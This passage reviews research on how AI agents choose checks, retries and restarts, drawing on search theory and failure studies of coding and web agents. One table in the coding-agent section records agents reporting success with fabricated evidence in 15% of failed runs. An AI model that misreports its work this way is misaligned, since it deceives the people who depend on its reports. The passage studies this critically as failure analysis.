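Some tests are useful because they show the agent which other tests to run. *Learning to Explore Through Information-Directed Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design*, a 2026 student project at Stanford by Zheng, includes a small artificial problem where "probes" narrow down the category that contains the solution. An agent that maximises immediate information gain never uses them. Zheng then prompted a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash, to estimate how much an action would reveal about the task and about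 which actions were worth taking. On programming problems in obscure languages, this agent's test pass rate was 7 percentage points higher than that of an agent prompted to consider only immediate gain. That simpler agent beat one that just reasoned and acted by about 5 points. Because the model estimated the gains itself, in bits, the experiment is better evidence for the prompts than for the mathematics behind them.

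### When to stop searching

Sometimes an agent must choose among options of uncertain quality and decide when the best one so far is good enough. The economist Martin Weitzman solved a version of this problem in 1979, in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*. Economists now call this version Pandora's box. A searcher faces several closed boxes, each with an unknown prize and a price for opening it. The searcher knows the odds for each box, can open them in any order, and can stop at any time and keep the best prize found.

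Weitzman's solution gives each box $i$ a reservation value $z_i$, defined by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(X_i - z_i,\,0)\big] = c_i,$$

where $X_i$ is the prize and $c_i$ the price of opening the box. A searcher who already held a prize worth exactly $z_i$ would be indifferent about opening it. The best policy is to open the box with the highest reservation value, and to stop once the best prize in hand is worth more than the reservation value of every box still closed.

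Suppose an agent wants to speed up a slow program. A rewrite takes 5 minutes to try and has a 20% chance of saving 100 minutes, and otherwise saves nothing. A known workaround takes 10 minutes and always saves 60. On average, the rewrite alone saves a net 15 minutes and the workaround alone saves 50. But the rewrite has a reservation value of 75 and the workaround has one of 50, so the agent should try the rewrite first and use the workaround if it fails. This order saves a net 55 minutes on average, compared with 53 if the agent uses the workaround first and then tries the rewrite. Trying a risky option early helps because the agent can drop it if it fails.

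The solution assumes that opening one box reveals nothing about the others. This assumption fits fault-finding poorly, because ruling out one cause makes the rest more likely. It fits better when an agent compares separate approaches to a task.

Suppose all the boxes are identical, and each has a known probability $p$ of containing a prize $V$ and is otherwise empty. Each box's reservation value is then $V - c/p$. If that is above zero, the searcher should keep opening boxes until one contains the prize, even after 50 empty ones, because an empty box doesn't change $p$ or $c$ for the next one. Failures are a reason to give up only if they lower the agent's estimate of $p$.

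### The case for repetition

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each attempt independently has a probability $p = 0.2$ of success, the chance of at least one success is 67% in five attempts and 89% in ten. An agent may not need to diagnose its failures if each attempt takes few resources and it can recognise a success.

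In the formula, $p$ must be the chance of success on the task at hand, not an average over many tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds 40% of the time on half of its tasks and never on the rest. Its average success rate is again 20%, but on a task chosen at random, at least one of ten attempts succeeds only about 50% of the time. A thousand attempts would do no better, because the failures on the second half of the tasks are persistent rather than transient.

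Repetition can help language models a lot, but this limit applies to them too. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) tested a model on real software problems, with up to 250 attempts at each, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt passed the project's tests. The share solved rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. But if every problem had had a 15.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, 25 attempts would have solved almost 99% of them.

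Repetition can also save time when attempts vary greatly in length. Suppose a search program finishes within one minute 20% of the time and otherwise takes 1,000 minutes. Letting it run takes about 800 minutes on average, while restarting it with new random choices whenever it hasn't finished after a minute takes about five minutes on average.

Carla Gomes, Bart Selman and their colleagues found patterns like this in the late 1990s in programs that solve logical puzzles and scheduling problems. The same program could finish the same problem almost at once or run for an extremely long time, depending on its random choices. The run times were heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of a run lasting longer than $t$ falls only as a power of $t$, so very long runs were too common to ignore. A few bad early choices could leave the program searching a huge region with no solution, and restarting let it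 search elsewhere.

*Optimal Speedup of Las Vegas Algorithms* (Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman, 1993) works out when to restart a program whose run time varies randomly. If the distribution of run times is known, no strategy beats restarting after a suitable fixed time, although for some distributions that time is infinite, meaning the program should never restart. If the distribution is unknown, the program can use time limits in the pattern 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, and so on. Its expected time is then worse than the best possible by at most a logarithmic factor. Most of the runs are short in case quick success is likely, but the pattern keeps adding longer ones in case it isn't.

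Restarting a job makes sense when the time it has already taken is a sign that it has gone wrong. But if a job makes steady progress and always takes ten minutes, stopping it after nine wastes nine minutes. The 20-minute build in the earlier example is this kind of job.

### Fresh attempts and retries in the same context

A language model usually samples each word from a probability distribution that depends on the text before it. If a harness starts an agent twice from the same instructions, and resets the files and services it works with, both runs draw from the same distribution and neither contains anything from the other, so for a given task they are close to independent. The agent may start by investigating the settings in one run and the network in the other.

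A retry within a run is different because the context has changed. In the notation used earlier, a fresh attempt draws its first action from $P(a \mid C_0)$, where $C_0$ is the starting context. After one failure, the agent draws from $P(a \mid C_0 \oplus (a_1, o_1))$, so the failed action and its error can influence what it does next. The influence may help, since the error may show what to change. It may also hurt, if the model carries on with the explanation it has already written down. In either case the attempts are dependent, and the chance of success within $k$ attempts becomes

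$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{k} (1 - p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the chance that attempt $i$ succeeds given that all earlier ones failed. If an agent starts at 30% and stays there, three attempts succeed 66% of the time. If its chances fall to 10% and then 5%, they succeed only 40% of the time. If it learns from each error and its chances rise, it does better than the independent formula predicts.

Even fresh attempts are only nearly independent, because they share the same model's gaps in knowledge and may all run into the same server outage. If a developer sets the model to always choose its most probable next word, most of the variation disappears, and a fresh attempt may repeat the old one almost exactly. A harness that restores files also cannot take back an email that the first attempt sent.

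A fresh start also discards what the agent has learned. In the failed build, an agent that had learned from the log that the settings file was missing would be foolish to start again without that fact. The harness can pass on a short note of what the agent found, but then the new attempt is no longer independent of the old one. An accurate note helps, but if it includes the mistaken theory that kept the first attempt from succeeding, the second may get stuck in the same way.

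### The cost of working out what to do

All these methods require calculation, which takes time and model queries. *Principles of Metareasoning* (Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, 1991) addresses metareasoning, or reasoning about how much to reason. It treats a computation as an action whose value is the expected improvement in the agent's eventual choice minus the loss caused by the delay. The agent should keep thinking while that value is positive, and then act.

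In the build example, reading the log before applying the fix saves 4 minutes on average. An agent that spent 5 minutes calculating whether to read the log would lose more time than reading it saves. The calculation can easily take that long, because comparing ten possible checks with four possible results each means working out 40 updated beliefs, even before considering any sequence of two checks.

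An agent can avoid most of this work with a simple rule, such as always reading a one-minute log before a 20-minute rerun. For circuits with many possible measuring points, De Kleer and Williams similarly recommend taking the first measurement that should cut the suspects roughly in half, rather than looking for the best one. Careful calculation also helps least when two options are nearly equal, because choosing the wrong one then makes little difference.

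An agent cannot calculate the exact value of every computation before doing it, because that would take further computation, which would need its own justification. Russell and Wefald therefore proposed approximations. In one, the agent considers a single computation at a time and assumes that it will act immediately afterwards. If no single computation would change the agent's choice but two together would, the agent stops thinking too soon. Choosing tests one step ahead has the same flaw.

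## What recorded runs show about repetition

Researchers measure how often agents repeat failed actions by labeling the steps in stored trajectories by hand, with a fixed rule, or with another language model. One trajectory in *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) shows a simple retry loop. In a simulated household, an agent cleaned a cloth and tried to put it in a cabinet. The simulator returns "Nothing happens" when an action fails, without giving a reason. The agent sent the same command more than 30 times, until the run ended.

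Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, looked for repetition in a sample of 120 runs, 40 from each of three bug-fixing agents (RepairAgent, AutoCodeRover and OpenHands). About ten of each agent's runs were successful, and the sample included 2,822 model interactions. For each pair of consecutive actions, they judged whether the second followed from the first, refined it, changed direction or repeated it. They counted running the same test twice without changing the code in between as a repeat, along with the same action in different words.

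| Agent | Repeated pairs in successful runs | Repeated pairs in failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent | 5.3% | 11.3% |
| OpenHands | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| AutoCodeRover | 0% | 7.3% |

All three agents repeated themselves more in failed runs. RepairAgent, which used GPT-3.5, a very weak model by current standards, had the highest rates. Its failed runs averaged 40 steps, so 11.3% means more than four repeats per run. AutoCodeRover and OpenHands both averaged about one repeat for every three failed runs. Their rates in the table differ because AutoCodeRover's runs averaged only 6 steps and OpenHands' averaged 29. AutoCodeRover's 0% is based on only about 50 pairs of actions.

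In RepairAgent's failed runs, 6.5% of results had no influence on the next action, compared with 0.9% in its successful ones. The agent often wrote that the previous fix had failed and that it needed to suggest a new one, without considering why the fix had failed.

### How the counting rule changes the rate

In the earlier retry-loop example, an agent ran a failing build four times and changed only the job's name before the last attempt. Four rules for counting repetition give different results for that run.

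| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Same command as the step before | 2 of 3 reruns are repeats |
| Same command and same result as an earlier step | 2 of 3 reruns are repeats |
| Same intent as the step before | 3 of 3 reruns are repeats |
| Ten steps without progress, using at most three different actions | No loop |

The first rule counts a retry even if it works, unlike the second, which is the one that Chen and colleagues used in DeLoop.

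The last rule comes from *Trace-to-Architecture* (2026), which applied it to a text-based simulation of science experiments. In that setting, progress means a change in the score, and loops that include the action "wait" don't count, presumably because waiting is sometimes right. The rule catches an agent that alternates between two useless actions, which a comparison of neighbouring steps would miss. However, it misses any loop shorter than ten steps, such as three pointless 20-minute builds that waste an hour.

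The choice of rule matters as much in real data. In the evaluation mentioned earlier, one model's repetition rate nearly doubled when the rule counted restated plans instead of identical calls.

### Moves that no reasonable strategy would make

*Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposed a metric that flags wasted actions without comparing them to a correct solution. The agents move around a grid one square at a time and must step onto a square to learn whether it holds a task. Some tasks have prerequisites, so an agent may have to return to a task it found earlier.

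The metric lists target squares, which are those the agent has not visited and those of any known tasks that are ready to complete. Once the final goal is ready, its square is the only target. A move is an error if it neither reaches a target nor brings the agent closer to one.

This test is not enough when there are several targets. An agent halfway between two unvisited squares can step back and forth forever, and each step takes it closer to one of them. The metric therefore also examines all moves since the agent last made progress by entering a new square or completing a task. It gives them a "stale score",

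$$S = \big(|E| - |V| + 1\big) + \sum_{e \in E} \max(m_e - 2,\,0) + \sum_{v \in V} \max(m_v - 2,\,0).$$

$V$ is the set of squares the agent has visited since then, and $E$ is the set of links between neighbouring squares that it has crossed. $m_v$ and $m_e$ are the number of times it has used square $v$ and link $e$. The first term counts closed loops in the agent's path, and the other two count uses of a square or link beyond the second. If there are several targets, a move that raises $S$ is an error even if it brings the agent closer to one of them.

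Suppose the agent steps from square A to square B and back. It has crossed one link twice, so $S$ is still 0. If it then steps to B again, the third crossing raises $S$ to 1, and the metric flags that move and every later move between the two squares. The metric allows two crossings because the best methods in graph theory for exploring an unknown map cross each link at most twice.

Park and colleagues tested 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They separated errors made when the agent needed to explore from errors made when it already knew where to go. The logarithm of the exploration error rate accounted for about 95% of the variation in success between models, while the other errors accounted for less than 1%. The strong link between exploration errors and success is partly due to the design of the task, because an agent that does not explore cannot find the squares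 it needs.

The metric works because the researchers know the whole map. Nobody has a complete list of what could be wrong with a failed build, so applying the metric to ordinary software work would require someone to decide which tests were still worth running.

### What coding agents do after a decisive mistake

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent figures for coding agents. It covers 1,184 failed and 610 successful runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The runs used seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each in three harnesses. A language model drafted the labels, and two people reviewed each run and decided the final labels. All seven models date from 2025, so the strongest current models may behave differently.

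In each failed run, the annotators marked the decisive error, meaning the mistake that in hindsight determined the failure, and the point of no return, after which the agent never got back on course. The median failed run lasted 27 steps. The decisive error typically came at step 7, the point of no return around step 12, and the first visible sign of failure around step 16. This table shows what agents mainly did after the point of no return.

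| Main behaviour | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Runs checks that can no longer help | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Reports success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |
| Gives up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |

In 39% of failed runs, the agent repaired the wrong problem or repeated the same approach, and these runs accounted for 68% of the wasted steps. A program that looks for identical commands would probably miss most of the runs in which the agent repaired the wrong problem, because the agent can keep trying new repairs.

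In one run, an agent using Gemini had to create a shared folder and a user group. It began its command with `sudo`, which runs a command with administrator rights, and got the reply `sudo: not found`. The `sudo` program was not installed, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission. Its next command created the folder without `sudo`, then used `sudo` in a second half that would run only if the first half succeeded. The same error came back, which meant that the folder now existed. The agent took the error as further proof that it could not create the folder, tried twice more in a different location, and finally built everything in the wrong place. Listing the contents of the parent folder would have revealed the mistake.

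Zhao and colleagues attribute 57.9% of decisive errors to information that was available but that the agent ignored, forgot or misread. The largest group, 30.7% of all decisive errors, came from agents acting on unverified assumptions. The annotators could identify the wrong assumption because they knew how the run ended, but an agent makes many assumptions and most of them may be right, so this finding doesn't show that agents should verify every one. Even a separate model that read the run so far and the task's requirements recognised at best 28.8% of the runs that had already passed the point of no return.

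Error messages and other signs of trouble were about equally common in successful and failed runs, at 74% and 72%. Agents responded to at least one such sign in 92% of the successful runs but only 37% of the failed ones. Part of this gap may come from how responses were counted, because in failed runs a response counted only if it came before the point of no return.

### Loops in recent coding agents

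Agents may now get stuck on failed edits much less often than they used to. *RepoLaunch* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to classify failed runs on real software problems, and found that less than 4% had fallen into a cycle of edits and errors. The figure for GPT-4 in an earlier study was 23.4%. The two studies used different tasks, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

Broader definitions give higher rates. In *PrefixGuard* (2026), reviewers read 500 failed runs from four benchmarks, which included web browsing and command-line work. They found repeated unsuccessful repairs in 119 runs and repeated misuse of a tool in 23. One benchmark supplied 75 of the 119, so the average is a poor guide to the rate for any particular kind of task.

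| Source | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| *RepoLaunch* | A cycle of failed edits | Under 4% of failed runs |
| Zhao and colleagues | The same approach for most of the steps after the point of no return | 15% of failed runs |
| *PrefixGuard* | Any repeated unsuccessful repair | 24% of failed runs |
| Bouzenia and Pradel, OpenHands | An action that repeats the one before | 1.3% of action pairs in failed runs |

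These rates are compatible because a run can contain a few repeated repairs without getting stuck in a loop, and an agent can pursue the same failing approach without sending the same command twice.

Other studies compare the number of edits in failed and successful runs. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) examined 500 runs of a coding agent, 123 of which failed. Failed runs went through the editing step 8.4 times on average, compared with 5.1 times for successful runs. The editing tool's error rate was 0.31 in failed runs and 0.12 in successful ones. In *TensorBench* (2026), Codex 5.3 made 2.6 times as many edits when it failed as when it succeeded. Claude 4.7, however, made 69 tool calls whether it succeeded or failed.

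### Hard tasks produce both repetition and failure

None of these comparisons shows that repetition causes failure, because hard tasks may lead to both. Suppose an agent repeats 5% of its actions on easy tasks and 20% on hard ones, whether or not it succeeds. It solves 80% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones. If it attempts equal numbers of each, repeats make up an average of 17% of its actions in failed runs and 8% in successful ones. Failed runs contain about twice as much repetition, even though repetition has no effect on success in this example. Bouzenia and Pradel found roughly the same ratio for RepairAgent.

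Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, showed how much a bug's difficulty can distort comparisons between failed and successful runs. They collected 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents, nearly all of which had attempted the same 500 real bugs. Every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. They then compared different agents on the same bug, using the 416 bugs that some agents fixed and others did not. In this comparison, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed runs, and they were longer on 263 of the 416 bugs.

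In the first comparison, each agent fails mostly on harder bugs, which take more steps whatever the outcome. The second comparison looks at different agents on the same bug, and better agents may work for longer. Isolating the effect of persistence would require many runs by the same agent on the same bug, but this dataset has only one run by each agent on each bug. A long run is therefore a poor sign that an agent is stuck.

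### Reading before editing

Reading the code before changing it is a way of checking first. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that agents that waited longer before their first edit tended to solve more bugs, with a rank correlation of 0.68 across the 19 agents. Claude 3 Opus typically edited immediately, while one agent using Claude Opus 4.5 waited until about step 9. Agents that spent a larger share of their steps on testing also tended to do better, with a correlation of 0.50.

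Two agents in the same harness took almost the same number of steps on a bug that needed a one-line fix. The agent using Claude Sonnet 4 read the code, reproduced the bug, made a single edit and tested it several times. The agent using GPT-4 found the right file but then edited it over and over, introduced 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests.

These correlations do not show that a given agent would do better if it read more. Each agent started editing at about the same step on every bug, however complex the fix, so the data contain little variation within an agent. Agents that read first also tended to have stronger models, and changing the model within one harness changed the success rate by as much as 51.5 percentage points. One agent fixed 78% of the bugs while spending almost no steps on tests, so a strong model can sometimes succeed with little testing.

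It is harder to say whether reproducing a bug first helps, because Mehtiyev and Assunção count scripts that reproduce a bug as testing. Agents often fail to reproduce the bug anyway. *RepoLaunch* reports that attempts to reproduce a problem or validate a fix mostly failed because the agents did not know how to run the software.

Agents can also find the right file and still fail to fix the bug. All 19 agents failed on 12 bugs that needed only small changes to one file. The best agent for each bug found the right file in all 12 cases and edited it in 10, but usually changed the place where the symptom appeared instead of the code that caused it. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) found that as models improve, failures shift from finding the code to fixing it. In failed runs, a model with 30 billion parameters missed the right file more than half the time, while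 two larger models mostly reached the right lines but wrote a faulty fix.

### Information never acquired and information overlooked

A check can help only if the agent lacks information it needs. To estimate how often that is the problem, *Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) examined 142 failed runs, with 3,656 turns, on tasks such as changing flights and managing medical records. The study divided each task into small units of work and classified the first one that went wrong, ignoring mistakes the agent corrected itself. Exploration failures, in which the agent did not gather the information it needed, made up 30% of failures for GPT-4.1, 27% for GPT-4.1 mini and 29% for o3. In the other failures, the agent misused information it had, broke a rule, ignored an instruction, or reached a limit on turns or text. These models are now old, and the classification method probably hides some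 loops because it records only the first mistake, not any repetition that follows.

In *ACCORD*, Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied the narrower question of whether the information an agent needed to avoid a failed "write" was already in its context. A write is an action that changes something, such as placing an order or deleting an email. They sampled 30 failed runs by GPT-5-mini on each of two benchmarks.

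| | ALFWorld (simulated household) | AppWorld (everyday apps) |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked: already in the context | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Incomplete: never acquired | 26.7% | 36.7% |
| Other | 6.7% | 30.0% |

In one case of incomplete information, a user asked an agent to delete a payment card from all their apps. The agent deleted it from one and assumed that no other app had stored it. Checking the other apps would have prevented this mistake, but more checking would do little for an agent that overlooks what it has already seen, such as one that reads `no such file` in a log and reruns the build anyway.

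The samples are too small for precise estimates. Ten cases out of 30 are compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 51%. Part of the difference between the columns may also come from how the runs were annotated, since a program matched text in the ALFWorld runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 judged the AppWorld ones.

*TRACE*, by Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues, is much broader, with about 10,000 trajectories from seven models on four benchmarks. It divides failures into those of planning and acting, of monitoring progress, and of evaluating the outcome. Some patterns recur across benchmarks and model families. Three of the seven models are small versions of Qwen3, with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, so a good part of the evidence comes from weak agents.

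Taxonomies differ on whether a loop is a kind of failure or a consequence of one. MAST, a widely used taxonomy of multi-agent failures, has a category for step repetition. *Diagnosing with Insights*, which draws partly on work by the same researchers, classifies step loops as control failures, separate from reasoning failures. Zhao and colleagues don't list repetition as a root cause because they treat it as something an agent does after its decisive error. One study could therefore classify the run in which the agent misread `sudo: not found` as a loop, while another classifies it as a false premise, so percentages from different taxonomies cannot be added or compared directly.

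### How often agents recover

Agents that keep going after an error often recover. Zhao and colleagues found that in 71% of successful runs, the agent had recovered from at least one error. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,403 individual errors in 1,259 runs in which agents operated websites and desktop programs. Two language models proposed the labels, and three researchers checked them all. The agents corrected 725 of the errors without outside help, typically within two or three steps, although the slowest recovery took 78.

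On desktop and browser tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors, and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9%. The gap was about the same on tasks where both models made errors, so it is not simply due to the models making errors on different tasks.

Agents finished 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Fixing only some errors helps so little because one remaining error can be enough to fail a task. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) shows that how much recovery helps also depends on the model. Among financial modelling tasks in which an error occurred, Claude Opus 4.6 fixed at least one error in 50% and finished 45% correctly. MiniMax M2.5 fixed at least one in 47% but finished only 9% correctly.

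Duan and colleagues also found signs that agents learn within a run. After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of later errors of a different type. The researchers suggest that agents reuse what worked the first time. But an agent may simply find that type of error easy, in which case it would have fixed the later one anyway.

In *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025), experts annotated 190 trajectories of agents that search for information. After poor results, effective agents changed their searches, while ineffective ones kept sending similar queries. The paper's measure of recovery counts a correct final answer as a recovery, so it cannot show whether better recovery leads to more correct answers.

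Agents also repeat failed actions in some successful runs. *AgentLens* compared successful runs with other successful solutions to the same bug and classed 10.7% of the runs as "lucky passes". In these, the agent retried blindly, undid its own progress, skipped verification or worked in a confused order, but its final code still passed the tests. Researchers who study only failed runs will miss this behaviour and may overstate how closely it is tied to failure.

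### Whether a repeat was reasonable

A count of repeated actions includes some that were good decisions. If an agent suspects that a test fails at random, rerunning it without changing the code is sensible, but Bouzenia and Pradel's definition counts the second run as a repetition. To judge the decision, an annotator would need to know how likely a transient fault was at the time, and the trajectory often contains too little information to estimate this.

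*Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) has a labelling rule that partly allows for this. A first failed attempt counts as exploration if it was reasonable and the agent learned something useful from it, such as that a path was wrong. Further attempts at an idea the agent has already ruled out count as noise, unless it meaningfully changes its approach. This rule fits the theory better than counting identical commands does. But someone still has to decide when the agent had ruled an idea out, and a network fault could still be the cause after one failed rerun.

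That decision depends on the agent's beliefs, which a trajectory does not record. Two agents may send the same command to rerun a build, one because it has considered several causes and thinks a network fault is the most likely, and the other because it has considered nothing else. Their written reasoning may show the difference, but often does not. In 172 of the 725 recoveries that Duan and colleagues recorded, the agent neither mentioned its mistake nor made an identifiable attempt to correct it. They give the example of an agent that switches back and forth between two product pages, learns nothing new, and then, for reasons an annotator cannot see, stops and chooses the right product.

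## Controlled tests of whether models choose the right information

Researchers often can't tell from a trajectory whether a retry was sensible, because it doesn't show what the agent believed. In a controlled test, they set the probabilities and prices themselves, so they can calculate the best choice at each step and compare it with the model's.

### Probabilities, reasoning and cost

Ding and colleagues began with a version of Pandora's box, the search problem introduced earlier. Exactly one of three boxes contains a prize worth 1. The agent can guess a box, which ends the game, or check one, which multiplies its eventual reward by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. If the most likely box has a probability above $\gamma$ of containing the prize, the agent should guess it at once, because checking any box first caps the reward at $\gamma$.

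They ran 100 of these games with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They varied whether the prompt gave the probability for each box and whether the model could reason in writing before it chose.

| Condition | Games that matched the best policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No probabilities, no reasoning | 11% | 0.441 |
| Reasoning only | 23% | 0.476 |
| Probabilities only | 20% | 0.436 |
| Probabilities and reasoning | 94% | 0.625 |
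| Best policy | 100% | 0.649 |

In one game, the probabilities were 0.04, 0.68 and 0.28, and $\gamma$ was 0.2. The agent should have guessed the second box immediately, for an average reward of 0.68. When the model was given the probabilities but did no reasoning, it checked the first box, then the second, and then guessed the third. The average reward for that plan is about 0.05.

The rise from 23% to 94% comes partly from having more information, since an agent that doesn't know the probabilities cannot follow a policy that depends on them. The rise from 20% to 94% shows the effect of reasoning more clearly, because the model had the probabilities in both conditions and only the reasoning differed. Even a small model can judge whether a check is worth running if it has the numbers and reasons about them.

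The match rates may measure optimal play slightly inaccurately. Ding and colleagues describe the best policy as checking the most likely box whenever its probability is at most $\gamma$, but with three boxes it is sometimes better to guess immediately. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 and $\gamma$ is 0.6, guessing immediately earns 0.5 on average and checking first earns 0.48.

Agents in real use rarely know the odds. In the file-reading task mentioned earlier, Qwen3-8B has to write a program that loads a data file and answers a question about it, but it sees only the file's name. The name can contain clues to the format, such as `_tsv`, which suggests that tabs separate the columns. The model can test three features of the format, including the column separator, or it can guess them and run the program. Every test and every run reduces the reward. One run reduces it as much as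 half a test, one test, two tests or four tests, depending on the setting.

An agent that took the penalties for tests and runs into account would guess more often when the penalty for a run was low. But the untrained agent and one trained on the task by reinforcement learning both ran at least one test before their first run, whatever the penalties were. The trained agent had an incentive to adapt, because its training reward included the penalties. Ding and colleagues then trained a separate, very small model to estimate the probability of each format from the file name, and put its estimates in the agent's prompt. With these estimates, the agent changed its behaviour when the penalties changed.

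| Agent | Tests per task | Runs per task | Correct answers | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 2.67 | 1.42 | 95.8% | 0.229 |
| Prompted, with probabilities | 2.51 | 1.41 | 94.5% | 0.240 |
| Trained | 2.13 | 1.39 | 99.7% | 0.259 |
| Trained, with probabilities | 1.98 | 1.46 | 99.1% | 0.268 |

Training raised the reward by 0.030, and adding probabilities raised it by only another 0.009, or 3.5%. The second gain was statistically significant only in the two settings where the penalty for a run was no larger than the penalty for a test. When runs carry a larger penalty, testing first is close to the best policy, so an agent that ignores the penalties loses little. A fixed rule that guessed the format from the same probabilities and ran the program straight away did about as well as the best agent in three of the four settings. It fell clearly behind only when the penalty for a run was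 as large as that for four tests.

The probabilities also have to be reasonably accurate. When Ding and colleagues replaced them with confident but wrong ones, the reward fell to 0.203, well below that of the trained agent without probabilities.

In a third task, the model could answer a factual question from memory or look it up first, which reduced the reward by 35% to 90%. It looked up 97.7% of the answers without reasoning and 61.4% with reasoning, though even with reasoning it adapted only weakly to the size of the reduction. To choose well, it needed to know its own chance of being right, but its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 62 percentage points on average. Ding and colleagues cut this gap to 3 points by adjusting the model's confidence to match its record on other questions. Putting the adjusted figure in the prompt raised the reward from 0.283 to 0.293.

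### Tests that cost more than they are worth

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven models on 324 scenarios about working with unreliable partners. The prompt states how often each partner succeeds, what each action costs and what the model will learn from it. The model makes three decisions in a row. Chu and Huang calculated the best choice for each by working through every possible sequence of actions and results.

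In 74 of the scenarios, the first decision is whether to pay to test one of two partners. Someone else may later replace one of the partners. Skipping the test is best in 32 of these scenarios, and testing is best in the other 42.

| Model | Unneeded tests bought (of 32) | Worthwhile tests skipped (of 42) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 13 | 4 |
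| Qwen3.8 27B | 14 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29 | 2 |

GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice in all 74 cases. The other six models ran unneeded tests more often than they skipped useful ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 often made both mistakes, so encouraging it to run more or fewer tests would fix one and worsen the other.

Some of these mistakes raise the total cost only slightly. In one scenario, a team working with an archive can pay 0.30 to test a junior colleague's work. The result would reduce later losses by only 0.046 on average, but every model except Sol bought the test. This raised the expected total cost from 10.009 to 10.262, or about 2.5%.

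But across all the models, 61 of the 108 unneeded tests would have had no value even if they were free. Like the server status page in the earlier example, they could give the model information without changing what it should do next. In 17 scenarios, neither available test could reduce later costs, yet Sonnet 5 bought one in 15 of them and Gemini in 12. Zhang cites *Not All Information Is Worth Asking For* (Lee and colleagues, 2026), which similarly found that language models pay for checks that cannot change their decision.

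Several models also overlooked useful information when it came as a by-product of ordinary work. In one of Chu and Huang's scenarios, two advisers each recommend a route. Reserving both routes costs 1.837 on average, slightly less than the 1.860 for relying on one adviser. But a model that reserves both learns only whether at least one route worked, while a model that relies on one adviser learns whether that adviser was right and can use this in later rounds. Over all three rounds, relying on one adviser costs less (8.681, compared with 9.282 for reserving both).

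In 15 scenarios, the best first action cost more up front but was worth it for the information it revealed. Sol chose it in all 15, Sonnet 5 in one and Haiku 4.5 in none. Seven of these scenarios had a counterpart that offered similar information as a paid audit. Sonnet bought the audit in all seven counterparts but never chose the informative action in the seven originals. It seems to respond to an option that is plainly a check but miss the same kind of information when an ordinary action would reveal it. An agent with this weakness might readily open a log but fail to consider what a rerun would reveal about the cause of a failure.

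Chu and Huang also tried giving the models exact probabilities for the partners' current reliability, in 24 other scenarios. This helped far less than it had in Pandora's box. GPT-6 Luna corrected four decisions but made three new mistakes, and Haiku 4.5 corrected six but made five. Most decisions were already right without the probabilities, which the models could have worked out from the rules in the prompt. In Pandora's box, Qwen3-8B had no other way to learn the odds.

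Each model was tested on each scenario only once, so the results do not show how much its choices vary between runs. The prompts also stated every rule and price, which real tasks rarely do.

Even telling an agent that each search loses points may have little effect on when it stops. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a search tool that sometimes returned only irrelevant text. When asked, the models called 97–100% of the failing tool's results useless. Yet after five useless results in a row, most models rarely stopped to answer from memory. The researchers then told some of the models that each search would lose them 0.05 points and a correct answer would earn 1. The three smallest models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, still kept searching until the last permitted step. Claude Haiku 4.5 switched to answering almost every question, whether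 or not the search results had been useful.

Agents can also keep inspecting after they have found a good option. In an example from *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026), an untrained model identified the best of 14 options early but still inspected all of them. The inspections cost 134 in total, and what it gained was worth about 93.

### Choosing which question to ask

In these tests, the model usually picks from a short list of checks, but an agent investigating a failure has to think of the checks itself. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2026), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, studied a similar problem using a version of Battleship. One player, the captain, has to find ships hidden on an eight-by-eight grid. On each turn, the captain either shoots at a square or asks a yes-or-no question of a partner who can see the whole board. The captain has a limited number of both shots and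 questions.

Forty-two people played 126 games, which gave the researchers a human standard. Some models wasted many of their questions. For example, 18.5% of those from Llama-4-Scout and 14.6% of those from GPT-4o could reveal nothing new. The researchers addressed this with a program that does the probability calculations for the model:

1. The program keeps a large sample of possible boards, weighted by how well each fits the shots and answers so far.
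2. The language model suggests several questions and turns each into a short piece of code that answers the question for any board.
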